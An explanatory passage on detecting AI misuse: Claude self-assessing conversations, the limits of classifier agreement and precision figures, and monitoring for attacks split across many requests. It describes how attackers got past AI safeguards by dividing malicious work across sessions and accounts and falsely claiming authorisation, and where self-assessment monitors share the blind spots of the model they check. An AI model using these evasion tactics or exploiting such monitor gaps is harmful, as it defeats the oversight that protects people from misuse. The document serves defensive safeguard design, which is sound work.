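*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute, because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few more words.

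A classifier trained on synthetic attacks needs examples of each harm, whereas Claude can recognise some harms from its general knowledge. Claude's assessments should also improve with each new model, without anyone generating new training data. The assessments cover every conversation, so reviewers can use them to find cases that the trained classifiers scored as harmless. This partly solves the selective labels problem, although a person still has to confirm the label.

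On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was itself a language model working from instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two models, and an attack that both miss doesn't lower it. If self-assessment correctly flags a conversation that the stronger classifier missed, that counts as a false positive.

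A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for automatic blocking. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful by the stronger classifier's standard, precision would be only about 7%. That may be enough for choosing which conversations to investigate, especially with a priority score to sort the flags.

The method's findings are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that it helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. This shows that self-assessment uncovered some gaps in the earlier safeguards, but not how many remain.

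A model that assesses its own conversations may miss some of the attacks that misled it. An attacker who persuades Claude that a break-in is an authorised security test may also mislead the assessor, because the same model is reading the same conversation. A separately trained classifier is less likely to make the same mistake, which is a good reason to keep both the classifier and self-assessment.

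### Misuse spread over many requests

Attackers can also split an attack across several conversations. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that researchers at the security group Talos read attackers' prompt logs and found that they had got around safeguards by dividing malicious work among sessions and by claiming to own the systems they were targeting.

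A better threshold won't solve this for a classifier that reads one conversation at a time. Suppose an attacker makes 20 requests, each 1.5 times as common among attackers as among harmless users. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a single request raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.015%. If all 20 were independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, raising the probability to 25%.

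The 20 requests are not really independent. A professional security tester might make all of them for honest reasons, so the true probability could be much lower. Still, the evidence comes from the combination of requests, which a training example containing only one conversation leaves out. Labelling each request as an attack would be worse, because the classifier would learn to flag ordinary requests that thousands of harmless users also make.

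One solution is to summarise interactions before judging them. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues have a language model summarise individual interactions and then summarise those summaries, so that a reviewer can see patterns that no single interaction reveals. They developed the method to monitor Claude's use of computers, where thousands of clicks on advertisements may be fraud even though a single click means nothing, and they describe the work as early research. A summary can omit an important detail, particularly if each step looked too ordinary to mention.

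The system also has to identify which requests belong together. Attackers can spread them over many accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did with 29 accounts, or over several AI companies, none of which sees the whole job. Some business customers don't let the AI company keep their conversations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that a tool for such customers entered public beta in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

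Builders could also make synthetic examples of this, as long as each example is a whole campaign. A language model could plan a harmful project, divide it into ordinary requests, and scatter them among unrelated work over several weeks and accounts. The harmless counterpart would be an honest project that needs many of the same requests, such as an authorised security test. The generator would probably split its projects in only a few ways, so logs like the ones Talos read are useful both as templates for synthetic examples and as test data. But builders will have even fewer real campaigns than real harmful conversations.
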